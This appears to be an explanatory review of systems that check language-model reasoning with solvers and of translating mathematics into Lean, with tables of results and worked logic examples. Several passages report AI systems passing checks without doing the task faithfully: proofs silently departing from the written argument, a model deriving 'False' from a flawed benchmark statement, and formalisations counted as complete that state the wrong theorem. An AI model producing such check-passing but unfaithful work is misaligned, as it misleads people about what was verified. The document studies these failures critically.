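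Most of the passes depend on the premise search. When Feng and colleagues switched it off, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, where only two chains passed, one of them with a wrong answer. They also adapted Explanation-Refiner to the task, treating the chain as the explanation and the model's answer as the hypothesis. It passed 14.8% of the chains on ProofWriter, 6.8% on SARA and 1.5% on BioASQ. Its precision on SARA was 92%, higher than VeriCoT's, but only about 25 chains passed, 23 of them with right answers.

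VeriCoT had the highest verified correct answer rate on all three datasets, which Feng and colleagues treat as one of their main results. This rate is a poor measure of a checker by itself, because a checker that accepted every chain would get the best possible score, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Comparing precision with overall accuracy is more useful, because a checker that accepted every chain, or accepted chains at random, would show no difference between the two.

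None of these measures directly tests whether the steps were right. Checking steps matters because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, yet the evaluation counts right answers. A direct test needs people to label the steps. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) built a dataset in which annotators marked each deduction as sound or unsound. They found that language models recognised unsound steps fairly well and that purely symbolic methods did worse. Their hybrid system, VANESSA, came closer to the language models. This suggests that using a solver does not by itself make a checker more accurate, but Sadeddine and Suchanek still argue for transparent methods because people can inspect how these methods reach a verdict.

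A chain of reasoning may not be how the model reached its answer, even if every step is sound. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues also try to check for this in *NSF-CoT*. Their system translates the given facts and each step into simple logical statements, and separately estimates which facts the model relied on when it wrote the step.

### A language model still judges the premises

VeriCoT's premise search can let in nonsense. For example, the paper notes that the system could list "the sky is purple" as a premise that a chain needs. VeriCoT therefore includes an optional check in which a language model judges the premises. For a premise from a document, the model judges whether the document supports it. For a common-sense premise, it judges whether the premise is acceptable in context and whether the step needs it.

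| Premises that the judge approved | ProofWriter | SARA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the document, and supported by it | 96.4% | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| Common sense, and acceptable | 90.5% | 83.9% | 93.0% |
| Common sense, and necessary | 77.4% | 77.0% | 81.1% |

Feng and colleagues take these figures as a sign of high quality. The figures are high for single premises, but a chain may need several. If a tax chain used three common-sense premises and each had an independent 83.9% chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable only 59% of the time. The pass rates in the previous table apparently come from runs without the judge, so some of the chains that passed probably rest on premises the judge would have rejected.

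The distinction between common sense and the source text also isn't very clear. In the example about Bob's farm work, the whole argument depends on the premise that anyone who does agricultural labour falls under the section. This is a claim about what a statute means, but VeriCoT labelled it common sense, so the judge would not have to find it in the text.

In VeriCoT, Z3 checks mechanically whether the steps follow from the premises, so anyone who runs it on the same formulas should get the same result. But the verdict also depends on the language model's judgement about what the steps mean and which premises to allow. VeriCoT prints the premises, and judging a list of short statements is easier than finding the hidden assumptions in a page of reasoning.

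Feng and colleagues also gave the verdicts back to the model so it could revise its chains, and used them to train a smaller model.

### LogicTrack checks while the model writes

VeriCoT checks a chain after the model has finished it. By then, one bad step may have spoiled everything that follows, and a user may already have read the answer. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each step as the model writes it and makes the model redo steps that score too low.

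The model has to write every step in three parts: the premises it uses, an explanation with any unstated assumptions, such as "a father is a parent", and the new conclusion. VeriCoT's language model has to guess the hidden assumptions afterwards, whereas here the reasoning model must state them itself. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, translates the three parts, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from the other two. The step then gets a score:

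score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem and not from the statement the model has to prove, any added common sense is acceptable, and the premises and assumptions can all be true together. Otherwise, it is 0. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the premises imply the opposite or if the translation still has syntax errors after several attempts. An undecided step gets partial credit, α, between 0 and 1. The weight λ sets how much fidelity counts.

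Hu and colleagues do not give values for λ and α. Taking 0.5 for both, purely as an illustration, the scores would be:

| Step | Fidelity | Verification | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good premises, conclusion follows | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Good premises, undecided | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Good premises, opposite follows | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bad premise, conclusion follows | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A step needs a score of at least 0.8 to pass, so only the first would. If α were 0.7, the undecided step would score 0.85 and pass too. Whether an undecided step passes therefore depends on constants that the reader doesn't know.

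Undecided steps get partial credit because a solver may fail to settle a valid step. That is fair when Z3 returns "unknown". But the definition of "undecided" also seems to include steps whose premises imply neither the conclusion nor its opposite, such as "Alex is round, so Alex is kind". Z3 can prove such a step invalid by finding a counterexample. VeriCoT would label the step ungrounded unless it found a suitable premise, while LogicTrack may give it the same credit as a valid step that was too hard for the solver.

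When a step scores too low, LogicTrack returns to the last accepted step, gives the model a short description of the error and has it continue from there. It allows two new attempts. If both fail, it accepts the highest-scoring candidate and moves on, since otherwise the model might never finish. A completed chain can therefore contain steps that failed the check.

A second threshold requires the average score of the chain so far to be at least 0.5. A step must score at least 0.8 to pass unless LogicTrack forces it through, so the average can fall below 0.5 only after LogicTrack has forced some bad steps through. After two forced steps with a score of 0, even a flawless third step brings the average to only 0.33, so LogicTrack rejects it.

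### More verified steps, but not always more right answers

Hu and colleagues tested seven small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025 on eight benchmarks, including ProofWriter, SARA, e-SNLI and QASC. The table shows the models' overall accuracy without and with LogicTrack. It also shows the share of questions on which the answer was right and every step passed, which is the same measure as VeriCoT's verified correct answer rate.

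| Model | Right answers | Right answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% → 52.8% | 18.4% → 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 16.3% → 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 23.8% → 41.4% |

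The second column of results rose a lot for every model, but part of that rise comes from allowing retries. LogicTrack gives the model up to three tries at each step and keeps one that passes, and the measure then counts how many steps pass. If a model had a 60% chance of writing a step that passes, and its attempts were independent, three tries would raise the chance to 94% (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936) even if the feedback were useless.

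Accuracy is a better test because LogicTrack doesn't use the correct answers. It rose for all seven models, but by only one to four points for most. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, mainly on ProofWriter (from 54% to 80%) and SARA (from 60% to 73%). It also reached exactly 100% on e-SNLI, which is questionable because human readers often dispute that dataset's labels.

The individual results are more mixed. Across the 56 pairings of seven models with eight benchmarks, accuracy rose in 29, stayed the same in 9 and fell in 18. Most of the falls were small. The two largest were for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions of QASC, from 85% to 75%, and for GPT-4o-mini on LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions that require logical reasoning, from 62% to 55%. In both cases the share of steps that failed the check also fell, from 45% to 16% for Llama and from 46% to 16% for GPT-4o-mini. The models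 did not change between the two runs, so LogicTrack must have steered them towards steps that Z3 could verify and away from some steps that led to the right answer. One possible reason is that the useful steps in such questions are often hard to formalise, while a step that restates something obvious passes easily.

LogicTrack did not always produce more verified steps either. For Gemini, the share of failed steps rose on three benchmarks, including SARA, where it went from 55% to 68%.

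An experiment on SARA tests the two parts of the score, fidelity and verification, separately. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 60.3% without LogicTrack, 71.0% with fidelity alone, and 73.2% with either verification alone or both. With Llama 3.1 8B, fidelity alone did slightly better, at 64.0%, than verification alone (62.5%) or both (63.6%). The fidelity check is largely a language model's opinion, plus a consistency test, and by itself it produced nearly the whole gain in accuracy. Verification, which tests whether the conclusion follows, mainly increased the number of steps that passed that same test.

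Checking fidelity is also the least mechanical part of LogicTrack. GPT-4o-mini both translates the steps and judges the premises, and it is instructed to be lenient and to flag only direct conflicts. When GPT-4o-mini is also the model under test, it writes the steps, translates them and approves their assumptions. Z3 would not detect a mistake that the model made consistently in all three roles.

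Hu and colleagues also compared their method with two more elaborate searches. Beam search keeps several partial chains going, and Monte Carlo tree search explores many continuations and returns to the promising ones. Simple backtracking produced the most verified reasoning with both models they tried, but Llama got slightly more answers right with beam search (65.4% against 63.6%). They later used LogicTrack's corrected chains as training data.

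### SymStep does without a judge

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's reasoning with an ordinary program that contains no language model. It is designed mainly for logic grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who owns which pet, lives in which house and so on. The model makes one claim at a time in a fixed form, such as "Alice, pet, Cat", and the program compares it with a table of the values still possible for each person. If the claim conflicts with earlier ones, the program rejects it and reports the conflict. Otherwise, the program accepts it, crosses "Cat" off for everyone else and fills in any cell that has only one value left. Because the claims have a fixed form, the program can read them without translation.

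SymStep's verdict is mechanical, but its test is much weaker than those of VeriCoT and LogicTrack, which both check whether a step follows from other statements. SymStep checks only whether the step is consistent with the claims already accepted, as Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge, so an invented claim passes if it doesn't contradict those claims. A false claim accepted early can even cause SymStep to reject a true one later.

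Usmanova and colleagues ran most of their tests with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. On 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, a published collection, SymStep solved 80%, and 97% when the program also gave hints about which cell to work on next. An ordinary chain of thought solved none, which is suspiciously low because some of these puzzles involve only two houses. Usmanova and colleagues found that a fault in the program that read the answers had affected similar 0% scores for a larger model, Claude Sonnet, on another set of puzzles.

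The hints seem to matter more than the checking. On six puzzles with three runs each, hints alone led to the right solution every time, while checking alone did so in 72% of runs. The model rarely contradicted itself, but without hints it sometimes repeated steps without making progress. Some hints nearly gave away the answer. In a transcript that Usmanova and colleagues print, two of the four hints list a single remaining candidate. On 35 algebra problems, which lack the grid structure that the program uses, checking without hints scored 66%, compared with 89% for an ordinary chain of thought.

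## Whether the formula says what the sentence says

Explanation-Refiner, VeriCoT and LogicTrack, unlike SymStep, use a language model to turn ordinary sentences into formulas. If a formula means something different from its sentence, the checker tests a different argument from the original, and its result doesn't show the mismatch.

Some translations are clearly right or wrong. For "x is positive", *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives x > 0 as a faithful formula and x < 0 as an unfaithful one. Other sentences are ambiguous and have more than one faithful translation. "Every boy kicked a ball" may mean that each boy kicked a ball, possibly a different one, or that they all kicked the same ball. The translator has to choose one meaning, and the choice can change the verdict.

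### Four kinds of error

A translation into logic can lose part of a sentence's meaning. Quan and colleagues (2025) give two translations of "The boy is inside of the building." Both contain a boy, a building and an event of being inside, with the boy as its agent. Only one makes the building the event's patient, the thing the boy is inside. According to the other, a building exists and the boy is inside something.

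A translation can also have the wrong quantifier. If a model translates "Some animals are mammals" as ∀x (Animal(x) → Mammal(x)), the formula means that all animals are mammals, and Isabelle will accept a proof that a frog is a mammal. This mistake is easy to make because English often leaves the quantifier out. "Dogs have four legs" is about dogs in general, while "Dogs are barking outside" is about a few dogs.

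Two formulas can each be correct by themselves but use different predicates for the same thing. One explanation from QASC includes the facts that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, and that proteins are sometimes coats of a virus. The model wrote "Proteins" in the first formula and "Protein" in the second, which Isabelle treats as unrelated predicates. The mismatch did no harm here because the hypothesis was about phospholipids, but it would have blocked any proof that needed both facts about proteins, as "Dress" and "Wearing" blocked the proof about the bartender.

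Finally, the translator can change the statement to be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ: n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass.

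A lecture from a 2026 mini-course at VIASM, a mathematics institute in Hanoi, gives an example with the opposite result. The claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but the Lean theorem assumes that p is prime and p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a two-step proof.

An error can therefore push the verdict either way. The direction depends on whether the formula is stronger or weaker than the sentence, and on the sentence's place in the argument:

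| | In the premise or explanation | In the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Formula too weak | Valid arguments may fail | Invalid arguments may pass |
| Formula too strong | Invalid arguments may pass | Valid arguments may fail |

Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem also covers zero, which makes it too strong. The lecture's theorem is too weak because it covers only primes equal to 4. Mismatched predicates mostly cause rejections because they break the links between sentences.

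This matters a good deal for systems that retry, such as Explanation-Refiner, which translates again after every rejection and stops at the first acceptance. An error that blocks a proof may disappear in one of up to ten retries, but an error that lets a bad argument through ends the loop and stays in the result.

### The same explanations, different scores

In their 2024 experiments with Explanation-Refiner, Quan and colleagues tested how much a model's score depends on its translations. They had GPT-4 do the translating and left the original model to plan the proofs and rewrite the explanations. With this change, the share of e-SNLI explanations that Llama2-70b successfully refined rose from 7% to 65%. Its low original score mainly reflected its weakness at writing formulas for Isabelle, rather than an inability to repair explanations.

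GPT-3.5 gained much less, rising from 44% to 48% on QASC and from 29% to 34% on WorldTree, presumably because its own translations were already usable. The other models still did worse than GPT-4 by itself, and Quan and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to GPT-4's better symbolic reasoning.

The 2025 experiments also show this dependence. Between 13% and 41% of the human-written e-SNLI explanations passed the first check, depending on the model and the pipeline. With GPT-4o-mini, 13% passed under Explanation-Refiner and 32% under its successor, Faithful-Refiner. The sentences and the model were the same in both runs, so neither figure can be taken as the share of human explanations that are valid. Translation doesn't explain the whole difference, because the newer pipeline also has a better proof search.

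### How Faithful-Refiner works

Quan and colleagues kept the event-based formulas and the overall loop of Explanation-Refiner and changed most of the stages in between:

1. The language model parses each sentence before translating it. In "The father and son kicked the ball", it finds the subject, the verb and the object, which become two agents, an event and a patient.
2. The model checks the quantifiers in its formulas and corrects any that claim too much.
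3. Isabelle reports syntax errors, which the model has up to five rounds to fix, and the system also tests whether the axioms contradict each other.
4. Sledgehammer searches for a proof. If it finds one, the explanation counts as valid, and the system keeps only the sentences that the proof used.
5. If the search fails, the model lists the explanation's basic claims and the if-then relations between them. SymPy, an ordinary algebra program, then derives further implications. From "if it is raining, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, kids cannot play outside", it derives "if it is raining, kids cannot play outside".
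6. The model uses these implications to write a proof sketch, and Sledgehammer tries to prove each step. A step that it cannot prove goes back to the model as feedback for rewriting the explanation.

In the older system, a valid explanation failed if the model planned the proof badly. Step 4 removes this defect because the model's plan matters only after the automatic search has failed.

The share of explanations that passed within ten rounds rose for all four models. Each cell below gives the result with Explanation-Refiner, then with Faithful-Refiner.

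| Model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% → 95% | 38% → 90% | 31% → 73% |
| GPT-4o | 71% → 89% | 26% → 79% | 13% → 56% |
| Llama3.1-70b | 51% → 78% | 18% → 68% | 15% → 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% → 77% | 20% → 71% | 4% → 47% |

GPT-4o-mini did better on every dataset with the new pipeline than the much larger GPT-4o had done with the old one. The new pipeline also cut the number of language model calls DeepSeek-V3 needed for a successful repair on e-SNLI from 28 to about 10.

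### Measuring faithfulness

A pass rate can rise because the translations are more faithful or because they are wrong in ways that help the proof. Quan and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness separately. They used a rule-based program to turn each formula back into rough English, then computed the cosine similarity between the result and the original sentence. This score approaches 1 as two texts get closer in meaning. Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79 on e-SNLI, 0.78 on QASC and 0.60 on WorldTree, compared with 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42 for Explanation-Refiner.

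This is some evidence of improvement, but the measure is crude. The good formula for the boy and the building translates back to "Boy in side building" and scores 0.93. The formula that omits the building translates back to "Boy in side" and scores 0.81, still above Faithful-Refiner's average for the whole dataset. Neither reconstruction contains a quantifier, so the score may also fail to distinguish "some" from "all".

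Human readers looked for such errors directly, in 100 randomly chosen theories per model. Their results are most interesting for the runs in which Quan and colleagues switched the quantifier check off. These are the figures for DeepSeek-V3:

| | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that passed, with the check | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| Explanations that passed, without it | 96% | 93% | 70% |
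| Quantifier errors, with the check | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Quantifier errors, without it | 16% | 35% | 38% |

(The published table attributes the lower error rates to Explanation-Refiner, but it counts the increases from them, so the label is probably a slip.)

Without the quantifier check, the model made more quantifier errors on all three datasets, but the pass rate barely changed and rose slightly on two of them. Isabelle cannot detect these errors because it accepts a false axiom such as "all animals are mammals" as readily as a true one. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the check was useless.

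A weakness of this check is that the model compares the formula with general world knowledge rather than with the sentence. If an explanation contains the false sentence "All animals are mammals," a faithful formula would also be false. The check would prompt the model to change that formula into something true, and the system would then score a better explanation than the one it received.

### Compiling and meaning the same in 2026

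The models in these experiments are from 2024, and formalisation has improved much since then, above all in mathematics. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes how translating research-level mathematics into Lean went from possible to easy in six months. In two or three weeks of September 2026, Armstrong and collaborators formalised several major theorems about fluid flow and a 145-page research paper of Armstrong's own. Formalising the paper took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of Lean. The work needed commercial coding agents on $200 subscriptions, and Armstrong has published the instruction files. In a similar case reported by Scientific American, the company Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only the paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, and Gauss produced around 120,000 lines of Lean.

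Armstrong's agents first write the key statements in Lean and then "freeze" them, so that no agent can later change a theorem to make it easier to prove. Somebody still has to make sure that the frozen statements were right to begin with.

Lean code compiles if Lean can read it and finds no errors, but compiling is a poor guide to whether the code means what the original text means. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, measured compilation and faithfulness to the original separately on LoCoBench, their collection of theorems with proofs. Its test set has 771 theorems without a public Lean version. Of these, 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on arithmetic and logic. The AIProver system translates such texts into Lean. It is built on an open-weight model and can work alone or as a specialist assistant to a coding agent. The table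 shows how often at least one of four attempts succeeded.

| System | Compiles | Compiles and states the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 and AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |

Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, the share of theorems that compiled fell by one percentage point, but the share with the right meaning more than doubled.

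The figures in the last column are probably somewhat too low. Two language models each compared the Lean code with the original formal text, and an English version of the Lean code with the English source. A translation had to pass all four comparisons. If each comparison wrongly failed a good translation 5% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, about 19% of good translations would fail (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). A coding agent also wrote the English versions of the Mizar theorems, so a mistake in them would count against a translator who followed the English exactly.

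When a reference formula exists, a prover can do part of the comparison. In training, AIProver gets credit if Lean's automatic methods can prove that its theorem and the reference imply each other. If they can prove only one direction, the translation is too strong or too weak. This test works only because the automatic methods are weak. Any two provable theorems imply each other, since each can be proved without using the other. A powerful enough prover could therefore prove "there are infinitely many odd numbers" equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes".

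Newer models do far better on shorter statements. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) had systems translate 227 university-level statements and asked two language models whether each translation was faithful. For eight earlier systems, the share of translations that compiled exceeded the share judged faithful by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The paper's own agent had the largest gap, with 87.2% of its translations compiling and 57.7% judged faithful. When people reviewed the agent's rejected translations, they confirmed that most contained real errors.

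The judge accepted 83% of the translations by two 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review of the 54 rejections found that only 4 were translation errors and that the judge had been wrong about the others. That is 4 errors in 454 translations, plus any the judge missed. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it helped grade its own work, but Zhang and colleagues had validated the review procedure against human labels. The best current models therefore seem to translate statements of this kind almost without error.

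It is less clear whether they do as well on everyday language. Xu and colleagues' e-SNLI run does not settle this, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a less capable model than those two, both wrote the translations and rated their faithfulness. The photo captions in e-SNLI are also vaguer than mathematics, and no library of exact definitions exists for them.

### Statements that nobody has read

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with such code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalisations before they were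 complete. Still, a reader who saw only that one of these papers "has a Lean proof" would wrongly think that Lean had checked its main theorem.

An expert can usually spot a mismatch by reading the Lean statement, as with Fermat and zero. This is harder when the statement depends on definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, does not yet contain. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Anyone who wants to know what the Lean theorem means would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

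Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable because if one of the groups were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be wrong too, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The same check would catch the mis-stated Fermat, but not the theorem about primes equal to 4.

Explanations in natural language inference are short enough that a person can read one in seconds, in both English and logic. The problem is how many there are, since the checker was meant to save people from reading each one.

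### A correct proof of a bad argument

The formal theorem can be exactly right while the formal proof differs from the one the author wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of this proof: the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative, so the product is too.

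This proof is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The model wrote a proof using the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. This does no harm if the goal is only to learn whether the theorem is true, but if the goal is to score the original proof, a wrong argument has passed. Jana and colleagues cite a separate benchmark, FaithformBench, on which such silent corrections were pervasive.

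Bastounis and colleagues found larger discrepancies between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof uses four extra derivatives to control a function, while the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean version derives a different bound on the pressure by a different method. Lean's check still establishes the final theorem, but it does not show that each step of the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim to have found an error in the written proof.

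They trace the problem to the design of such systems, in which the model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it and no step compares that proof with the original. If the original is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can solve the problem in general. They prove that no translator can always either give a faithful formula or correctly report that a sentence cannot be translated.

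Their example is a textbook author who defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0, has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This holds for every number r. But perhaps the equation has a solution for every n, in which case there is no smallest n without one, and "r" refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues hold that the remark then has no faithful translation, so the translator must find out whether n exists. The proof that it cannot always do so goes roughly as follows:

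1. Polynomial equations can encode computer programs. For any program, there is an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Nine unknowns are enough. This comes from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method of deciding whether such equations have solutions.
2. The author's number therefore exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs forever.
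3. No algorithm can decide this for every program. It is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a program stops on one given input. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not always answer this one.
4. Definitions with more alternations of "there is" and "for all" lead to problems of any height in the standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. A translator that could handle them all would be solving problems beyond every level of it.

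Trying translations until Lean accepts one does not solve this problem. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so the author's number does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In the Lean version, n is therefore 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the remark even though the number it describes does not exist.

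The theorem is correct, but it concerns a translator that must answer in every case, and it doesn't establish how often a real translator makes mistakes. A practical system may decline to answer. Similarly, programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. The captions in e-SNLI don't define numbers through equations in nine unknowns. A translator could have a 1% error rate on university mathematics without contradicting the theorem.

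The translator probably doesn't have to settle whether n exists, either. It could write the existence claim into the formula: there is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution, and if r = 1/(n + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Bertrand Russell analysed phrases like "the smallest n" this way in 1905. If there is no such n, the formula is false and nobody can prove it. The unsolvable question then becomes part of finding a proof, where mathematicians already expect unsolvable questions.

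Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the author assumes that n exists without asserting it, so Russell's version changes the meaning. Philosophers of language have argued about this for decades. But Russell's version seems clearly better for scoring reasoning, because an argument about a number that doesn't exist should fail. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper as of early December 2026.

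The practical part of their case is stronger than the theorem. A loop that stops when Lean accepts a statement will sometimes stop at one that is wrong because of a default value such as Lean's 0. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar problem when they switched their agent's tools on and off. Feedback from Lean produced most of the agent's gain in compiled statements, but nearly half of that gain was statements that failed the test of meaning.

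Using a language model to judge whether a translation keeps its meaning does not always help. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other language models had done most of the system's checks for faithfulness. Lean users soon examined the results. Meta counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalised, but a user who read them reported that none were accurate. Another found that the only algebraic geometry results proved were those already in Mathlib.

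## What acceptance and rejection establish

If every formula means exactly what its sentence means and the checker accepts the argument, then the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise and the explanation are true. An accepted explanation can still be worthless, because its sentences may contradict each other, one of them may be false, or it may only repeat what it was supposed to explain.

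### Contradictory premises

Take the premise "Pip is a penguin" and an explanation with three facts: every penguin is a bird, every bird can fly, and no penguin can fly. Together they prove that Pip is a piano:

1. Pip is a penguin and therefore a bird, so Pip can fly: Flies(pip).
2. An "or" statement is true if either half is true, so Pip can fly or is a piano: Flies(pip) ∨ Piano(pip).
3. No penguin can fly: ¬Flies(pip).
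4. Line 3 rules out the first half of line 2, which leaves the second: Piano(pip).

Every step is correct, so a proof checker will accept the argument. The same steps would prove any other hypothesis.

Faithful-Refiner, a 2025 system by Quan and colleagues, tests for contradictory premises by replacing the theorem's conclusion with "False", which is never true, and trying to prove the result. Premises that can all be true together never entail "False", so if the prover finds a proof, the premises contradict each other and the language model has to revise the axioms. The test needs to include the premise about Pip, since the three facts alone are consistent because all three are true in a world without penguins.

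A prover may fail to prove "False" even when the premises contradict each other. Z3 can give a firmer answer, since "sat" for the premises alone means that they are consistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small model that learned to recognise inconsistent premises. Z3 had returned "unsat" for both a hypothesis and its negation, so the model queried the premises alone and got "unsat" again.

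A prover can derive any statement from contradictory premises, so contradictions that nobody tests for can lead to wrong labels. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that labels hypotheses as true, false or uncertain. A prover can change a label after the system adds derived statements to the premises. The prover changed 378 labels, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52 cases, the formalised premises contradicted each other, and the prover chose "true" because it tried each hypothesis before its negation. Another 28 changes also rested on contradictory premises and were correct only because the right label happened to be "true".

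Nearly all of the 41 errors were on the ProverQA dataset. If the system had refused to change a label whenever the premises conflicted, the share of correct changes on ProverQA would have risen from just under 80% to 96.4%. But its overall accuracy there would have fallen by 1.5 points, because it would have lost answers that were right by luck. A benchmark that counts only final labels can therefore give a system a lower score for taking a sensible precaution.

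Mathematical statements that look fine can also contain contradictions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with a minimal period N. The Lean version assumed that 0 was not a period of the word, but under its own definition 0 is a period of every word. A model derived "False" from this contradiction and used it to prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. Lean checked the proof correctly. The error was in the statement, which has since been fixed.

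*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for such cases, which replaces the goal with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the same proof. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof does not depend on the goal, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The researchers added this check after a formalised statement about Fresnel integrals passed their faithfulness test even though two of its assumptions could not both be true.

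### False premises and restatements

The second fault needs only one bad sentence:

1. Every snake is a tetrapod: ∀x (Snake(x) → Tetrapod(x))
2. Every tetrapod has four limbs: ∀x (Tetrapod(x) → FourLimbs(x))
3. Sid is a snake: Snake(sid)
4. So Sid has four limbs: FourLimbs(sid)

Biologists count snakes as tetrapods because snakes descend from four-limbed animals, so line 2 is false. A checker cannot detect this because its only information about snakes is in the formulas. If someone adds the fact that no snake has four limbs, the premises become contradictory and the test for "False" can detect the contradiction. But that person has to know which fact to add, and the contradiction doesn't show which sentence is wrong. VeriCoT's optional premise check instead uses a language model to assess whether the premises are true.

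The third fault is an explanation that restates the conclusion. For any premise p and hypothesis h, the explanation "if p, then h" is valid:

p, p → h ⊨ h

A prover can detect the crudest cases of this. Every valid explanation entails "if p, then h". If the reverse also holds, the explanation adds nothing to the claim that h follows from p. "A violin is an instrument" passes this test because it also covers violins that nobody is playing.

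Subtler cases need human judgement. In the photo album example, the version that Isabelle accepted includes the claim that any woman who peruses a photo album has a book with her. This claim would also pass the test, because it covers women without the black-framed glasses and red wicker chair mentioned in the premise, but it is still very close to a restatement. A checker therefore cannot detect falsehood, and it can detect triviality only when the restatement is nearly exact.

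### What human readers found

Quan and colleagues had people review the explanations from Explanation-Refiner's two best models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The reviewers judged whether the refined sentences were factually correct and whether each explanation merely repeated or paraphrased the premise and hypothesis.

No false sentences were found in the accepted explanations for e-SNLI or WorldTree. On QASC, 2.27% of GPT-3.5's accepted explanations and 1.82% of GPT-4's contained one. Isabelle had accepted 44 explanations from GPT-3.5 and 55 from GPT-4, so each percentage appears to represent a single explanation. The paper's example of a false sentence is the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs.

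Quan and colleagues describe the number of trivial explanations as relatively low. None occurred on e-SNLI. They were most noticeable on WorldTree, where the explanations are longest and the models sometimes added no information.

These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. GPT-4 had 84 accepted explanations on e-SNLI and 37 on WorldTree. Even with no errors in either sample, the true error rates could plausibly be as high as 3.5% and 8%. The paper also doesn't report how many people read the explanations or how often they agreed.

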